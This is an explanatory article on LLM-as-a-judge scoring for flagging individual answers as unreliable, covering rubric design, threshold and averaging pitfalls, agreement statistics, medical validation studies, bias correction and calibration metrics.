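# Using automated LLM-as-judge quality scores to flag unreliable responses: calibration, thresholds and failure modes

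## How a second model scores an answer

A large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind ChatGPT, writes fluent text whether or not the content is true. One way to catch its bad answers is to have a second language model, the judge, give each answer a score, which can be a number or a verdict. Developers call this technique LLM-as-a-judge. They first used it to compare chatbots, by running two on the same questions and keeping the one with the better average score. Some developers now also score individual answers when users request them, to decide whether each should carry a warning.

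This newer use, flagging individual answers, requires more reliable scores. An average over hundreds of answers can be about right even when many of the individual scores are wrong, because errors in opposite directions cancel. But whether a user sees a warning depends on the score for one answer, so errors can't cancel.

The usual starting point for the method is *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, by Zheng, Chiang, Sheng and colleagues (2023). They used strong models such as GPT-4 to grade chatbots' replies to 80 multi-turn questions, and found that the verdicts came close to human preferences, though the judges also favoured longer replies and replies in a particular position in the prompt. They mainly studied which chatbot people would prefer, which is a different question from whether a single reply is true.

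### From question to warning

Suppose a customer asks a shop's AI assistant, "How many days do I have to return an item?" The first model replies, "You have 60 days from purchase," but the shop allows 30.

Software copies the question and the answer into a prompt for the judge. Snowflake, a data company that has tested such judges, lists the usual parts of that prompt: general instructions, the judging criteria, a few worked examples, the output scale and the text to grade. The criteria and a description of what earns each grade make up the rubric. The judge returns a score, often with a sentence or two of reasoning. The software flags any answer that scores below a threshold, and a flag that the user can see is called a warning.

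LiteLLM is a program that routes companies' requests to language models. *LLM-as-a-Judge*, the manual page for its scoring feature, describes each step. The operator writes the criteria and assigns them weights, which must add up to 100. In the sample configuration, helpfulness ("Is the response helpful and correct?") has a weight of 60 and tone has a weight of 40. The judge scores each criterion from 0 to 100 and returns a weighted overall score, and the default threshold is 80. Each scored answer requires one extra call to a model.

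If an answer scores below 80, the operator can have LiteLLM block it, or log the verdict and release it. A developer who wants to show the answer with a warning would have to build that from the logged score. If the call to the judge fails, or LiteLLM cannot parse the judge's response, LiteLLM releases the answer and logs the failure. On a screen that shows warnings only for low scores, the customer could not tell an answer that passed from one that the judge never scored.

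### What the judge would need to know

Relevance is whether the reply addresses the question. The judge needs only the question and the reply to assess it. LlamaIndex's *Answer Relevancy and Context Relevancy Evaluations*, a tutorial for a library that connects language models to documents, has a typical template. The judge checks whether the reply matches the subject of the question and whether it attempts to address the question's particular focus. Each yes earns one point, and the software divides the total by two. The reply "You have 60 days from purchase" earns both points.

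According to Langfuse's *Answer relevance evaluation for LLM applications*, a relevance score measures how well an answer fits the question. It does not measure whether the facts are right or whether any document supports them. Because the judge doesn't need a known answer, developers can run the score on live traffic.

The LlamaIndex tutorial also shows how little an average reveals about any one answer. GPT-3.5-turbo, acting as judge, gave full marks to 250 of 276 replies, half marks to 5 and zero to 21, so no reply received the mean score of 0.915.

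Accuracy is whether the reply's claims are true, and the judge needs the facts to score it. A general-purpose model cannot check a particular shop's return period unless that information was in its training data or is in the prompt. The judge may well have learned widely published facts, but it may also be missing the same facts as the first model, and those are the facts the first model is most likely to get wrong.

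Completeness is the hardest of the three to score, because the judge has to know everything the answer should have contained. Microsoft's *Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) evaluators*, a guide to the company's scoring tools, gives the example of a shop that accepts returns within 30 days with a receipt but offers only store credit for gifts. The reply to "What is the return policy?" mentions only the 30-day rule and the receipt. Someone who sees the question and reply without the policy has no reason to suspect that anything is missing. Microsoft therefore requires a known answer as an input for its completeness score.

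AWS's *Use metrics to understand model performance* defines completeness more narrowly, as how well the response answers every question in the prompt. The judge can partly assess this from the question. If a customer asks about the return period and the delivery cost, and the reply covers only the return period, the judge can detect the omission. It can't detect from the question alone that the reply also left out the rules for gifts.

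Developers also set different boundaries between these dimensions. In AWS's *Anthropic Claude Sonnet 4.0*, the completeness prompt for use with a known answer tells the judge to set accuracy aside and credit a reply that addresses the request "even if the information provided is incorrect". The version for use without a known answer lacks that instruction, and for factual questions it tells the judge to check that the requested information is present "accurately and completely". Microsoft's relevance score covers accuracy, completeness and direct relevance together, although its only inputs are the query and the response. A "low relevance" warning could therefore indicate an off-topic reply in one product and a suspected factual error in another, so anyone interpreting a score has to read the prompt behind it.

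### What the judge compares the answer with

A reference answer is an answer accepted as correct. When the prompt includes one, the judge only has to compare two texts, without needing to know the facts itself. If the reference is "30 days" and the reply is "60 days", they conflict. Any error in the reference can therefore make the score wrong. AWS's *Anthropic Claude Opus 4.5*, a set of prompts for a newer judge, explicitly counts a reply as correct if it agrees with the reference, even if the reply "is not truthful".

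Test questions usually come with reference answers, but a question a customer has just typed rarely does. *UQLM* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) makes this point when introducing a software package for detecting false answers as a model generates them.

Retrieved documents are the common substitute. In retrieval-augmented generation, the system first searches a collection of documents, such as the shop's help pages, and passes the best matches to the first model along with the question. The judge can receive the same passages and check whether they support the reply. Developers call this groundedness or faithfulness, and it doesn't establish that the reply is true. In OpenLIT, a monitoring tool, the judge scores the reply against any context the developer supplies, not against real-world knowledge. Its documentation gives the example of a context containing "2+2=5". If the shop's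 help page still shows an old 60-day limit, the reply "60 days" is grounded but out of date, and a customer who relies on it could miss the current deadline by a month.

A reply can also count as well grounded because it contains very little. In the AWS prompts, an evasive response with no information is faithful by default. Bouchard and colleagues add that methods that compare a reply with its source text can wrongly pass a reply that only repeats the prompt's wording.

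In reference-free scoring, the judge sees only the question and the reply. That is enough to score relevance, but to score accuracy the judge must rely on what it learned in training. Prompts do not always account for this. The AWS prompt for scoring correctness without a known answer begins by stating that the judge has a question, a candidate response and a reference response, and that a correct candidate contains the same information as the reference. It then supplies only the question and the candidate. The mention of a reference looks like a leftover from the version that includes one, and the AWS page for the newer judge repeats the same wording. In practice, a judge without a reference can do little except compare the reply with the answer it would have given itself. Good results from a judge that had a reference answer are therefore weak evidence about how the same judge performs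 without one, and a live warning system usually runs without one.

### Ways to produce the score

A simple method is to ask the second model to rate the answer on a scale. Microsoft uses 1 to 5 and LiteLLM uses 0 to 100. A pass/fail verdict is even simpler. Databricks has developers write rules in ordinary language, and its judge returns pass or fail with a written rationale.

The package that Bouchard and colleagues describe offers four templates for scoring correctness, all of which end up between 0 and 1:

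| Template | What the judge may answer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | incorrect, correct | 0, 1 |
| Ternary | incorrect, uncertain, correct | 0, 0.5, 1 |
| Continuous | any value in the range | 0 to 1 |
| Five-point Likert scale | one of five grades | 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 |

Scores on the same range can mean different things. In the ternary template, 0.5 means the judge is unsure. On AWS's three-level correctness scale, the midpoint means the reply is partially correct. A user might reasonably want a different warning for a reply that may be wrong than for one that is partly wrong.

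OpenAI's tutorial *Building an LLM-as-a-judge evaluation to detect hallucinations with Braintrust* includes a small comparison of how well a judge catches errors under three scoring formats. GPT-4o made up answers to questions about short passages it had not seen, which left 270 answers known to be false. GPT-4o then judged them with an expert's answer in the prompt. The ideal score for each was 0. When the judge rated answers from 1 to 10, the average was about 0.05 after rescaling to a 0-to-1 range. Asking it to write out its reasoning first made the result slightly worse, at about 0.08, apparently because the reasoning led it to give partial credit. The best result, about 0.02, came from having the judge choose among five descriptions (the submission agrees with the expert but leaves things out, agrees but adds things, contains the same details, conflicts, or differs in ways that don't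 matter), each with points set by the developer.

That ranking deserves some caution because the test contained no correct answers. A judge that returned 0 for everything would have ranked first. The way points were assigned also slightly favoured the winner, because an answer that agreed with the expert but added details scored 0, and the prompt that produced the false answers had asked for superfluous details wherever the model knew the truth.

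A more laborious approach splits the reply into separate claims and checks them one at a time. Ragas' *Nvidia Metrics*, part of the manual for an open-source scoring library, describes two scores of this type. Answer Correctness takes three model calls, two to break the reply and the reference answer into standalone statements and one to classify those statements. Faithfulness takes two, one to list the claims in the reply and one to check them against the retrieved text. Unlike a single rating, this approach lets the developer see which claim failed. The final score is still a summary, so if nine out of ten claims are supported, a score based on the share of supported claims is 0.9 even if the tenth is the one the user wanted to know about.

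Another method looks beneath the judge's written answer. A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens, and before each piece it assigns a probability to every candidate. Where the judge is about to write its rating, the software can read off the probability of each possible rating and compute a weighted average,

$$s = \sum_k k \cdot p(k),$$

where $k$ runs over the ratings on the scale and $p(k)$ is the probability of rating $k$. Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023) used this weighting in *G-Eval*, a method for grading machine-written text. Say the judge puts probability 0.5 on a rating of 5, 0.3 on a 4 and 0.2 on a 1. Its written rating would most likely be 5, while the weighted score is 2.5 + 1.2 + 0.2 = 3.9. The finer scale helps to separate answers that would otherwise tie at 5. It also hides something, since 3.9 looks like a mild reservation and the judge in fact put a one-in-five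 chance on the lowest grade. And the method needs access to the probabilities, which, as Bouchard and colleagues note, some model providers do not expose.

Finally, developers can ask more than once. The Answer Accuracy score in Ragas uses two prompts. In one the judge compares the reply with the reference answer, and in the other the two texts swap roles, to counter any tendency to favour a text because of where it stands in the prompt. Each prompt yields a rating of 0 (no match), 2 (partial match) or 4 (exact match). Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025), in *Judge's Verdict*, a study of 54 models as judges, write the calculation as

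$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{S_1}{4} + \frac{S_2}{4}\right), \qquad S_1, S_2 \in \{0, 2, 4\}.$$

The score can only be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. A score of 0.5 can come from two ratings of "partial match" or from one "exact match" and one "no match". In the second case the ratings contradict each other, but the average doesn't show this. If only one rating is valid, Ragas uses that rating as the score.

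The same idea applies to repeated runs of one prompt and to panels of different models. Bouchard and colleagues' software returns each judge's score along with the average, minimum and median. More runs reduce the effect of chance variation in one judge's ratings, but they don't correct an error that the judge makes every time. A panel helps with such an error only if some of its models don't make it.

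### How an average can hide a wrong answer

Return to the customer and the 60-day reply, and assume a judge that knows the true period. On a scale of 1 to 5 it gives the reply 5 for relevance, 5 for completeness (the question had one part, and the reply addresses it) and 1 for accuracy. The average is

$$\frac{5 + 5 + 1}{3} \approx 3.67.$$

With a threshold of 3, Microsoft's default for each of its 1-to-5 scores, the average passes and the customer sees no warning, even though the judge found the error. A rule that uses the lowest of the three scores flags the reply, because 1 is below 3. The median would be worse than the average, because it is 5.

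Giving accuracy more weight helps only to a limited extent. With weight $w$ on accuracy and the rest shared by the two perfect scores, the overall score is $5 - 4w$, which drops below 3 only when $w$ is more than one half. The sample weights in the LiteLLM manual have a similar weakness. A reply that scores 100 for tone needs only 67 for "helpful and correct" to reach 80.2 overall and clear the threshold of 80.

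Guardrails AI, a library for checking model output, avoids the problem by letting the developer set a separate minimum for each criterion. The drawback is that more good answers get flagged. If each of three scores wrongly falls below its minimum for 5% of good answers, independently of the others, about 14% of good answers will get at least one flag. That may be acceptable when a wrong answer would be about money or medicine, but it depends on how often the answers are wrong.

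### Counting the errors of a warning system

Two things can go wrong with a flag. A false alarm is a flag on an answer that is correct, and a miss is a wrong answer that gets no flag. Take an invented system that has produced 1,000 answers:

| | Flag | No flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 60 | 40 (misses) | 100 |
| Correct answers | 90 (false alarms) | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 150 | 850 | 1,000 |

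The base rate is the share of all answers that are wrong, here 100 out of 1,000, or 10%. Recall is the share of wrong answers that get flagged, here 60 out of 100, or 60%. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are wrong, here 60 out of 150, or 40%.

Precision is the most relevant figure for someone reading a warning. In this system, a flagged answer has a 40% chance of being wrong, compared with 10% for all answers, so most warnings appear on correct answers. An unflagged answer still has about a 5% chance of being wrong (40 out of 850).

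These figures depend on the setting as well as the judge. If the first model improves until only 20 answers in 1,000 are wrong, an unchanged judge that still catches 60% of wrong answers and flags 10% of correct ones will flag 12 wrong answers and 98 correct ones. Its precision falls to about 11%.

High recall with few false alarms depends on discrimination, which is how reliably correct answers score higher than wrong ones. Calibration is how closely the scores, read as probabilities, match the share of answers that are correct. If a judge is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it scores 0.8 are correct. A judge can have either property without the other. One that gives every correct answer 0.95 and every wrong answer 0.90 discriminates perfectly, but a reader who takes 0.90 to mean "probably fine" will be wrong every time, and a threshold of 0.8 will flag nothing. If 90% of a system's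 answers are correct, a judge that gives every answer 0.9 is perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding which answers to flag.

Han and colleagues describe a hypothetical judge that scores answers 0.3 points lower than human raters do. Its scores rise and fall with the humans' scores almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.95, where 1 is the maximum), but its agreement with them is only moderate. Someone who checked only the correlation would think the judge was ready to use, set a threshold based on human scores, and flag far too many answers.

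Poor calibration is the easier of the two faults to fix. With enough answers that people have marked right or wrong, a developer can recalibrate the judge by fitting a function that converts its raw scores into probabilities. If the function only stretches or shifts the scale, the answers stay in the same order, so a judge that often ranks wrong answers above correct ones will still do so.

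## Comparisons of judge scores with expert ratings

The most direct way to check a judge is to have experts rate the same answers and compare the results. Expert time is expensive, so the samples are usually small. *Artificial Authority* (Genovese, Hegstrom and colleagues, 2026), a review of language-model judges in healthcare, reports that Chung and colleagues needed 1,618 hours of clinicians' time to label 13,290 statements for VeriFact, their fact-checker for hospital records. Most of the comparisons below also come from medicine.

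### Why 90% agreement can mean very little

Raw agreement is the share of answers on which judge and expert give the same verdict. Suppose both check 100 answers from the shop's assistant:

| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert says wrong | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Expert says correct | 2 | 88 | 90 |
| Total | 4 | 96 | 100 |

The judge and the experts agreed on 90 of 100 answers, but the judge flagged only 2 of the 10 that the experts rated wrong. A judge that passed every answer would also have agreed with the experts on 90.

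Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that luck alone would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance if each rater flagged answers at random at their own overall rate. In the example the expert passes 90% of answers and the judge passes 96%, so by chance both would pass the same answer 0.90 × 0.96 = 86.4% of the time and both would flag it 0.10 × 0.04 = 0.4% of the time. So $p_e$ is 0.868, and kappa is (0.900 − 0.868) / (1 − 0.868), or about 0.24. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. By a common convention, 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial" and anything higher is "almost perfect", but these labels are not based on what a warning system needs.

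Correlation measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. A constant gap between them, as in Han and colleagues' hypothetical example, does not change the correlation.

None of these figures means much until you know how well the experts agree with each other. If two doctors disagree about one answer in six, no judge can agree with both of them on every answer.

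### Accuracy

*Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment* (Bulla, Lavinsky and colleagues, 2026) tested four language models on 400 questions about eyes from YouTube comments. Each model answered every question under four different prompts, producing 6,400 answers. Two other models, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek V3, judged every answer, and Llama 3.3 70B broke ties. The judges graded accuracy as pass or fail, and an answer failed if it contradicted the reference answer or contained anything clinically incorrect. They graded completeness and empathy on three levels each. A senior ophthalmologist and an ophthalmology resident then independently rated the same 640 answers. The table gives kappa, with raw agreement in brackets.

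| Dimension | Judge and senior | Judge and resident | Senior and resident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.788 (89.5%) | 0.745 (87.5%) | 0.664 (83.8%) |
| Completeness | 0.436 (73.3%) | 0.471 (76.7%) | 0.572 (79.5%) |
| Empathy | 0.791 (89.7%) | 0.736 (86.7%) | 0.650 (82.2%) |

The judge agreed with the senior doctor's accuracy ratings more often than the resident did, partly because the senior doctor had written the reference answers in the judge's prompt. The judge was therefore comparing each answer with the opinion of the same person whose ratings it was tested against. Live systems don't have such reference answers.

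The choice of answers matters even more, because it may make the judge look better at finding errors than it is. To get enough errors to study, the researchers picked the 640 answers so that the judge had marked about half of them wrong, whereas it had marked only about 5% of the full 6,400 wrong. The judge and the senior doctor disagreed on the accuracy of about 67 answers. Suppose these split evenly between errors the judge missed and correct answers it marked wrong. Then the doctor considered about 34 of the roughly 340 passed answers in the sample wrong, or one in ten. If the same rate held for all the 6,100 or so passed answers, the judge would have missed about 600 errors and caught fewer than 300. Its recall would be close to 90% in the sample but about 30% in the full set. The 30% is only an illustration, because the even split is an assumption and the passed answers in the sample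 may not be typical. Still, a kappa of 0.79 from a sample like this is compatible with a judge that misses most errors in ordinary use.

The study closest to a live warning system, *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* (Collaco, Wood and colleagues, 2026), comes from the Mayo Clinic. It collected 1,285 exchanges between 112 surgical patients and an AI assistant. The judge received the patient's question, the reply, details of the procedure and passages from approved clinical guidance, but no reference answer. It could also draw on a separate knowledge base. Gemini 2.5 Flash both wrote the replies and judged them.

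The judge first decided whether a question fell within the assistant's remit, then whether the assistant had handled it properly, which gave four verdicts. It matched the physicians on 93.1% of exchanges, with a kappa of 0.852. When the researchers reduced the four verdicts to correct and incorrect, agreement was 93.4% and kappa was 0.837. They had refined the prompt on 132 simulated questions and didn't change it afterwards, so the result doesn't come from tuning the judge to the test.

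The judge flagged 372 replies, and the physicians considered 322 of those wrong, a precision of 87%. The physicians found 357 wrong replies in all, so recall was 90%. These are good results, but precision was high partly because 28% of all replies were wrong. If only 5% were wrong and the judge's error rates stayed the same, it would flag about 45 wrong replies and 51 correct ones in every 1,000, and precision would fall to 47%.

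Many of the false alarms arose because the judge and the physicians applied different standards. Collaco and colleagues reviewed 50 replies that the physicians had accepted and the judge had not. The judge marked 25 of them as incomplete or not specific enough, for instance because they didn't address the timing the patient had asked about. It marked down another 10 for generic or overcautious advice to seek emergency care. A patient might well want to know that a reply skipped the question about timing, but a warning that the reply "may be inaccurate" would misdescribe the problem.

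Only an appendix to the paper reports how often the physicians agreed with each other. The headline figures compare the judge with a consensus that two physicians reached, with a third joining when needed. A consensus is easier to match than an individual's ratings. If three doctors are each right 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently, any two of them agree on 82% of yes-or-no questions, but their majority verdict is right about 97% of the time. A judge exactly as accurate as each doctor would agree with that majority on 88% of questions, so it would seem better than the doctors, who agree with each other on only 82%.

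### Completeness, tone and difficulty

The ophthalmology judge did worst on completeness, where its kappa with the senior doctor was 0.436. The two doctors agreed more closely with each other, but their kappa was still only 0.572, so some of the disagreement arises because people differ on when a patient's question has been answered. The judge also gave higher completeness scores than the senior doctor did.

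Diekmann and colleagues, whose study is summarised by Genovese and colleagues, tested five open models as judges of 1,080 answers to patients' questions. Three experts labelled each answer, and the median label was treated as correct. On average, the judges matched that label 97.6% of the time on whether an answer agreed with scientific consensus, 68.2% on whether anything was missing, and 48.6% on empathy. One judge matched it only 13% of the time on missing content. The experts were unanimous on about two-thirds of the answers. The 97.6% may overstate how well the judges detect errors, because serious errors were rare in this set and a judge that approved nearly every answer would also score well.

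Wilhelmi, Bartsch and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Nationwide Multicentre Evaluation of Guideline-Grounded Large Language Model Chatbots*, found an even wider spread between dimensions. They ran ten chatbots for people with rheumatic diseases in Germany and used gpt-oss-120b to judge all 6,291 replies. Two experienced rheumatologists rated 100 randomly chosen exchanges on three-grade scales. The measure of agreement is Gwet's AC2, an alternative to kappa.

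| Dimension | Judge and rheumatologist 1 | Judge and rheumatologist 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Patient-centredness | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Correctness | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Completeness | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| Readiness for patients | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Difficulty of the question | 0.15 | 0.19 |

The two rheumatologists' agreement with each other ranged from 0.60 to 0.97 across the six dimensions. The judge agreed with them less than they agreed with each other on readiness for patients and on difficulty. It gave the top grade for readiness to 22% of replies, while the rheumatologists gave it to 93% and 86% of the replies they rated. If the chatbots had shown a warning whenever the judge gave a lower grade for readiness, 78% of replies would have carried one. The judge's agreement with one rheumatologist was 0.38 on a seventh question, whether the reply followed the clinical guideline. The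 researchers had also used the 100 rated exchanges to refine the judge's prompt, so even these figures may be optimistic.

The choice of AC2 affects how the safety result should be read. Wilhelmi and colleagues chose Gwet's measure to avoid the kappa paradox, in which kappa can be very low even though raters almost always agree, because nearly every answer falls into one category. But Gwet's measure can be high even when a warning system misses every unsafe answer. Suppose an expert marks 2 answers in 100 as unsafe and the judge marks 2 different ones. They agree on 96 answers, but the judge has found none of the unsafe ones. Kappa is −0.02, while Gwet's coefficient for yes-or-no verdicts (AC1) is 0.96 because its estimate of chance agreement is much lower when one category is rare.

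This happened with the chatbots. The judge's agreement with both doctors on safety was above 0.9, but the rheumatologists confirmed only one of the 11 replies it marked as potentially unsafe, a precision of 9%. That reply said that patients could inject cortisone under the skin during flares. Recall is unknown because nobody checked all of the other 6,280 replies.

### Grades, comparisons and error checks

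A judge that does well at one kind of verdict may do badly at another. *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* (Pakull, Warmer and colleagues, 2026) tested six open-weight models on German texts from a university hospital. The texts were summaries and letters, so the results may not carry over exactly to chat answers. Depending on the task, the judge graded a text from 1 to 5 on several criteria, picked the better of two texts, or checked a passage for errors. Clinicians had already done the same tasks. The table gives Gwet's coefficients, with ranges from the worst to the best combination of model and prompt.

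| Task | Among the clinicians | Judges and clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Grade summaries of medical reports | 0.96 | 0.62 to 0.87 |
| Grade summaries of nursing notes | 0.80 | 0.69 to 0.86 |
| Pick the better discharge summary | 0.78 | 0.20 to 0.50 |
| Find errors in letters to patients | 0.89 | 0.52 to 0.88 |

Pakull and colleagues took one of the best-aligned judges for each type of task and counted how many decisions would change if it replaced the clinicians. For grading, 57.2% of the grades would change, even though the grading rows look reassuring and the best judges appear to match the clinicians on nursing notes. A judge can be one point off most of the time and still have a high coefficient, because the coefficient for grades gives partial credit: on a five-point scale, a grade that is one point off gets 94% of the credit for an exact match. But if a system warns users about anything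 below 4, the difference between a 3 and a 4 determines whether they see a warning.

The judge's errors were also systematic. On the report summaries, it rated accuracy 0.66 points too high on average, so a threshold based on clinicians' grades would miss texts that the clinicians would have flagged. It rated thoroughness too low on both sets of summaries, whereas the ophthalmology judge rated completeness higher than the senior doctor did. Its errors on usefulness went in opposite directions for reports and nursing notes. Developers therefore have to measure the gap on their own answers rather than apply a correction from another study, such as "subtract half a point".

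When the judges compared two discharge summaries, the winner changed in 41.7% of cases, partly because the judges favoured text written by a language model.

Finding errors is the task most like flagging. The chosen judge caught 90% of the major and critical errors that at least one oncologist had marked, with a plausible range of 82% to 95%. This was the highest recall of any setup tested, but the judge raised so many false alarms that its overall agreement with the oncologists was the lowest, at 0.52. With the same prompt, a version of the model that reasons at length before answering raised fewer false alarms, but its recall dropped to 62%. The lowest recall, from another combination of model and prompt, was 13%.

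Pakull and colleagues also report that the judges' grades diverged most from the clinicians' where the clinicians were unanimous, but this finding depends on the measure. They compared the whole distribution of the judge's grades with that of the clinicians' grades, so where all the clinicians gave a 4, any other grade counted as a large gap. Measured as distance from the clinicians' median grade, the judges' error was slightly smaller where the clinicians agreed. The evidence therefore doesn't establish that judges do worst on the cases that ought to be clearest, though it does show that they can disagree with unanimous experts.

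Combining several judges doesn't reliably help. Genovese and colleagues describe work by Verga and colleagues in which a panel of smaller models agreed with people at a kappa of 0.906 on trivia questions, compared with 0.841 for GPT-4 alone. In the German audit, a majority vote of three models brought no such benefit.

### When the experts are wrong

All of these studies treat the expert's verdict as correct, but experts are sometimes wrong. The senior ophthalmologist and the resident gave opposite yes-or-no verdicts on the accuracy of 16% of the answers, about 100 in all, so one of them was wrong each time by the study's own criteria. When a judge's verdict on one of these answers matched the resident's, its measured agreement with the senior doctor fell, even if the resident was right.

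Genovese and colleagues report that in one project GPT-4o, judging answers to medical questions, flagged errors that the human reviewers had missed, including drugs in an answer about asthma that don't treat asthma. An agreement table counts such a detection as a disagreement, which lowers the judge's agreement score even though the judge was right.

The opposite problem, where the judge and the expert make the same mistake, is harder to detect because their agreement counts as evidence that the judge is reliable. One of the rheumatology chatbots relied on an outdated German guideline and stated that no JAK inhibitors, a type of drug, were approved for a form of spinal arthritis. If an expert and a judge had both relied on that guideline, they would both have passed the reply, and their ratings would have matched. Finding this kind of error requires an independent check of the facts.

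Easy samples raise agreement too. If most of the answers are plainly right or plainly wrong, almost any judge will match the experts, so high agreement is weak evidence of how well the judge rates borderline answers, where users most need a warning. Collaco and colleagues cite a study by Williams and colleagues, based on real questions from community health workers, in which the best judge did as well as the human raters on only 4 of 11 criteria.

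### Good averages from unreliable verdicts

A judge can be good at ranking systems but noticeably worse at judging single answers. In *CUS-QA*, Libovický, Helcl and colleagues (2025) measured both abilities on the same data. They wrote questions about Czechia, Slovakia and Ukraine that many local people but few outsiders could answer, and had several language models answer them. Two native speakers checked each answer against the reference answer, agreeing on correctness with an average kappa of 0.84. The judge, Llama 3.3 70B, also saw the reference answer.

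The judge's ranking of the models on text questions correlated with the human ranking at 0.95 to 0.97, depending on how strictly people had marked. For single answers, the correlation between the judge's scores and human scores was 0.72 to 0.79. For a second judge, trained specifically for judging, it was 0.67 to 0.71.

Ranking the systems was the easier task because there were only a handful of them, and the best was often 15 to 20 percentage points more accurate than the others. A judge could therefore make many mistakes and still rank them correctly.

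The judge's mistakes also largely cancelled out. Out of every 100 answers to text questions, it wrongly passed about 5 and wrongly failed about 4. People accepted 33 answers and the judge accepted 34, so the totals hide the fact that about 9 of its 100 verdicts were wrong. The same thing happened in the Mayo Clinic comparison, where the physicians put the assistant's accuracy at 72.2% and the judge put it at 71.1%, even though they disagreed about 85 replies.

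Libovický and colleagues noticed that the judge often misjudged answers to the same questions, such as those about the singer Karel Gott or the football club Baník Ostrava, whichever model had answered them. They found no pattern that explained these errors. In a live system, some users would repeatedly get wrong verdicts because of the subject they ask about, even if the verdicts were accurate on average.

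Correlations for single texts can be much lower when the task is less clear-cut. Genovese and colleagues report that G-Eval, which weights ratings by their probabilities, reached a correlation of at most 0.514 with human ratings of individual summaries. When rating summaries, neither the judge nor the raters had anything as definite to check as the name of a football club.

### Correcting an average

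If the judge's mistakes don't cancel, its average will be wrong, but a developer can correct it. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapt a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for imperfect medical tests:

$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{observed rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

The observed rate is the share of answers the judge passes, and the true rate is the share that are actually correct. Sensitivity is the share of correct answers that the judge passes. Specificity is the share of wrong answers that it flags, which is its recall as a warning system. The developer estimates sensitivity and specificity from a smaller set of answers that people have labelled.

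Say a judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, and it passes 600 answers out of 1,000. The corrected rate is

$$\frac{0.60 + 0.70 - 1}{0.90 + 0.70 - 1} = \frac{0.30}{0.60} = 0.50,$$

so only 500 of the answers are correct, and the raw figure flattered the system by ten points. The error doesn't always run that way. With this judge, the raw figure is too high when fewer than 75% of answers are correct and too low when more than 75% are. If sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, the judge passes right and wrong answers equally often, and the formula fails because it divides by zero.

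The correction still works if the share of correct answers differs between the labelled set and live use, but it assumes that the human labels are right and that the judge's two error rates stay the same. If live questions are harder than the labelled ones, the judge will probably make more mistakes and the corrected figure will be off. If the developer chooses which answers to label based on the judge's verdicts, as in the ophthalmology sample, simple counts from those labels would give the wrong sensitivity and specificity.

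It also takes a fair number of labels. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, with the same judge as above, about 200 labelled answers are needed to estimate the true rate to within a range of ten percentage points. Using the labels without a judge may work better. When the researchers tested seven current models as judges on people's votes between pairs of chatbot replies, none was accurate enough to beat simply estimating the rate from the human labels alone. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

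The correction can't change any individual verdict. In the example, the operator now knows that 150 of the 600 answers the judge passed are wrong, but can't tell which ones. A customer whose 60-day reply is among those 150 therefore still sees no warning.

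## Tests of scores against known answers

Some questions, such as arithmetic problems and programming tasks with tests, have answers that can be checked without relying on anyone's opinion. Researchers can use these questions to compare a judge's scores with whether the answers are correct, instead of with an expert's ratings. They can then see whether answers that score 0.8 are correct about 80% of the time.

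### Measuring calibration and ranking

Let $S$ be the judge's score, from 0 to 1, and let $Y$ be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The judge is calibrated if

$$P(Y = 1 \mid S = s) = s$$

for every score $s$ that it gives. The condition holds or fails for a particular mix of questions and answers, so one judge can be calibrated on questions about delivery and far off on questions about warranties.

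A rubric may define a rating of 8 out of 10 as "accurate apart from small slips", which is not a probability. Dividing the rating by ten gives a number that looks like a probability, but a developer has to test it on labelled answers to find out whether it works as one.

Suppose a judge scores ten answers, five of which are correct:

| Score | Answers | Correct | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
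| 0.9 | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.60 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each group:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\lvert \bar{s}_b - \bar{y}_b \rvert$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in group $b$, $\bar{s}_b$ is their average score and $\bar{y}_b$ is the share that are correct. The example gives 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.30. The judge is overconfident because its average score is 0.8 but only half the answers are correct.

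Real scores rarely fall into neat groups, so researchers sort them into ranges, such as 0.8 to 0.9, and the measured calibration error depends on the ranges they choose. Small groups also inflate this error. With four answers scored 0.9, the share correct can be 0.75 or 1 but not 0.9, so even a perfectly calibrated judge would show a gap.

The Brier score needs no groups. It is the average squared distance between each score and what turned out to be true:

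$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(s_i - y_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better. A correct answer scored 0.9 adds 0.01 to the sum of squared errors, and a wrong answer with the same score adds 0.81. The ten answers add up to 2.92, for a Brier score of 0.292. This is worse than the 0.25 a judge would get by scoring every answer 0.5.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. For example, five correct and five wrong answers make 25 pairs. If the correct answer has the higher score in 16 pairs, the same score in 7 and the lower score in 2, AUROC is (16 + 3.5) / 25 = 0.78, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

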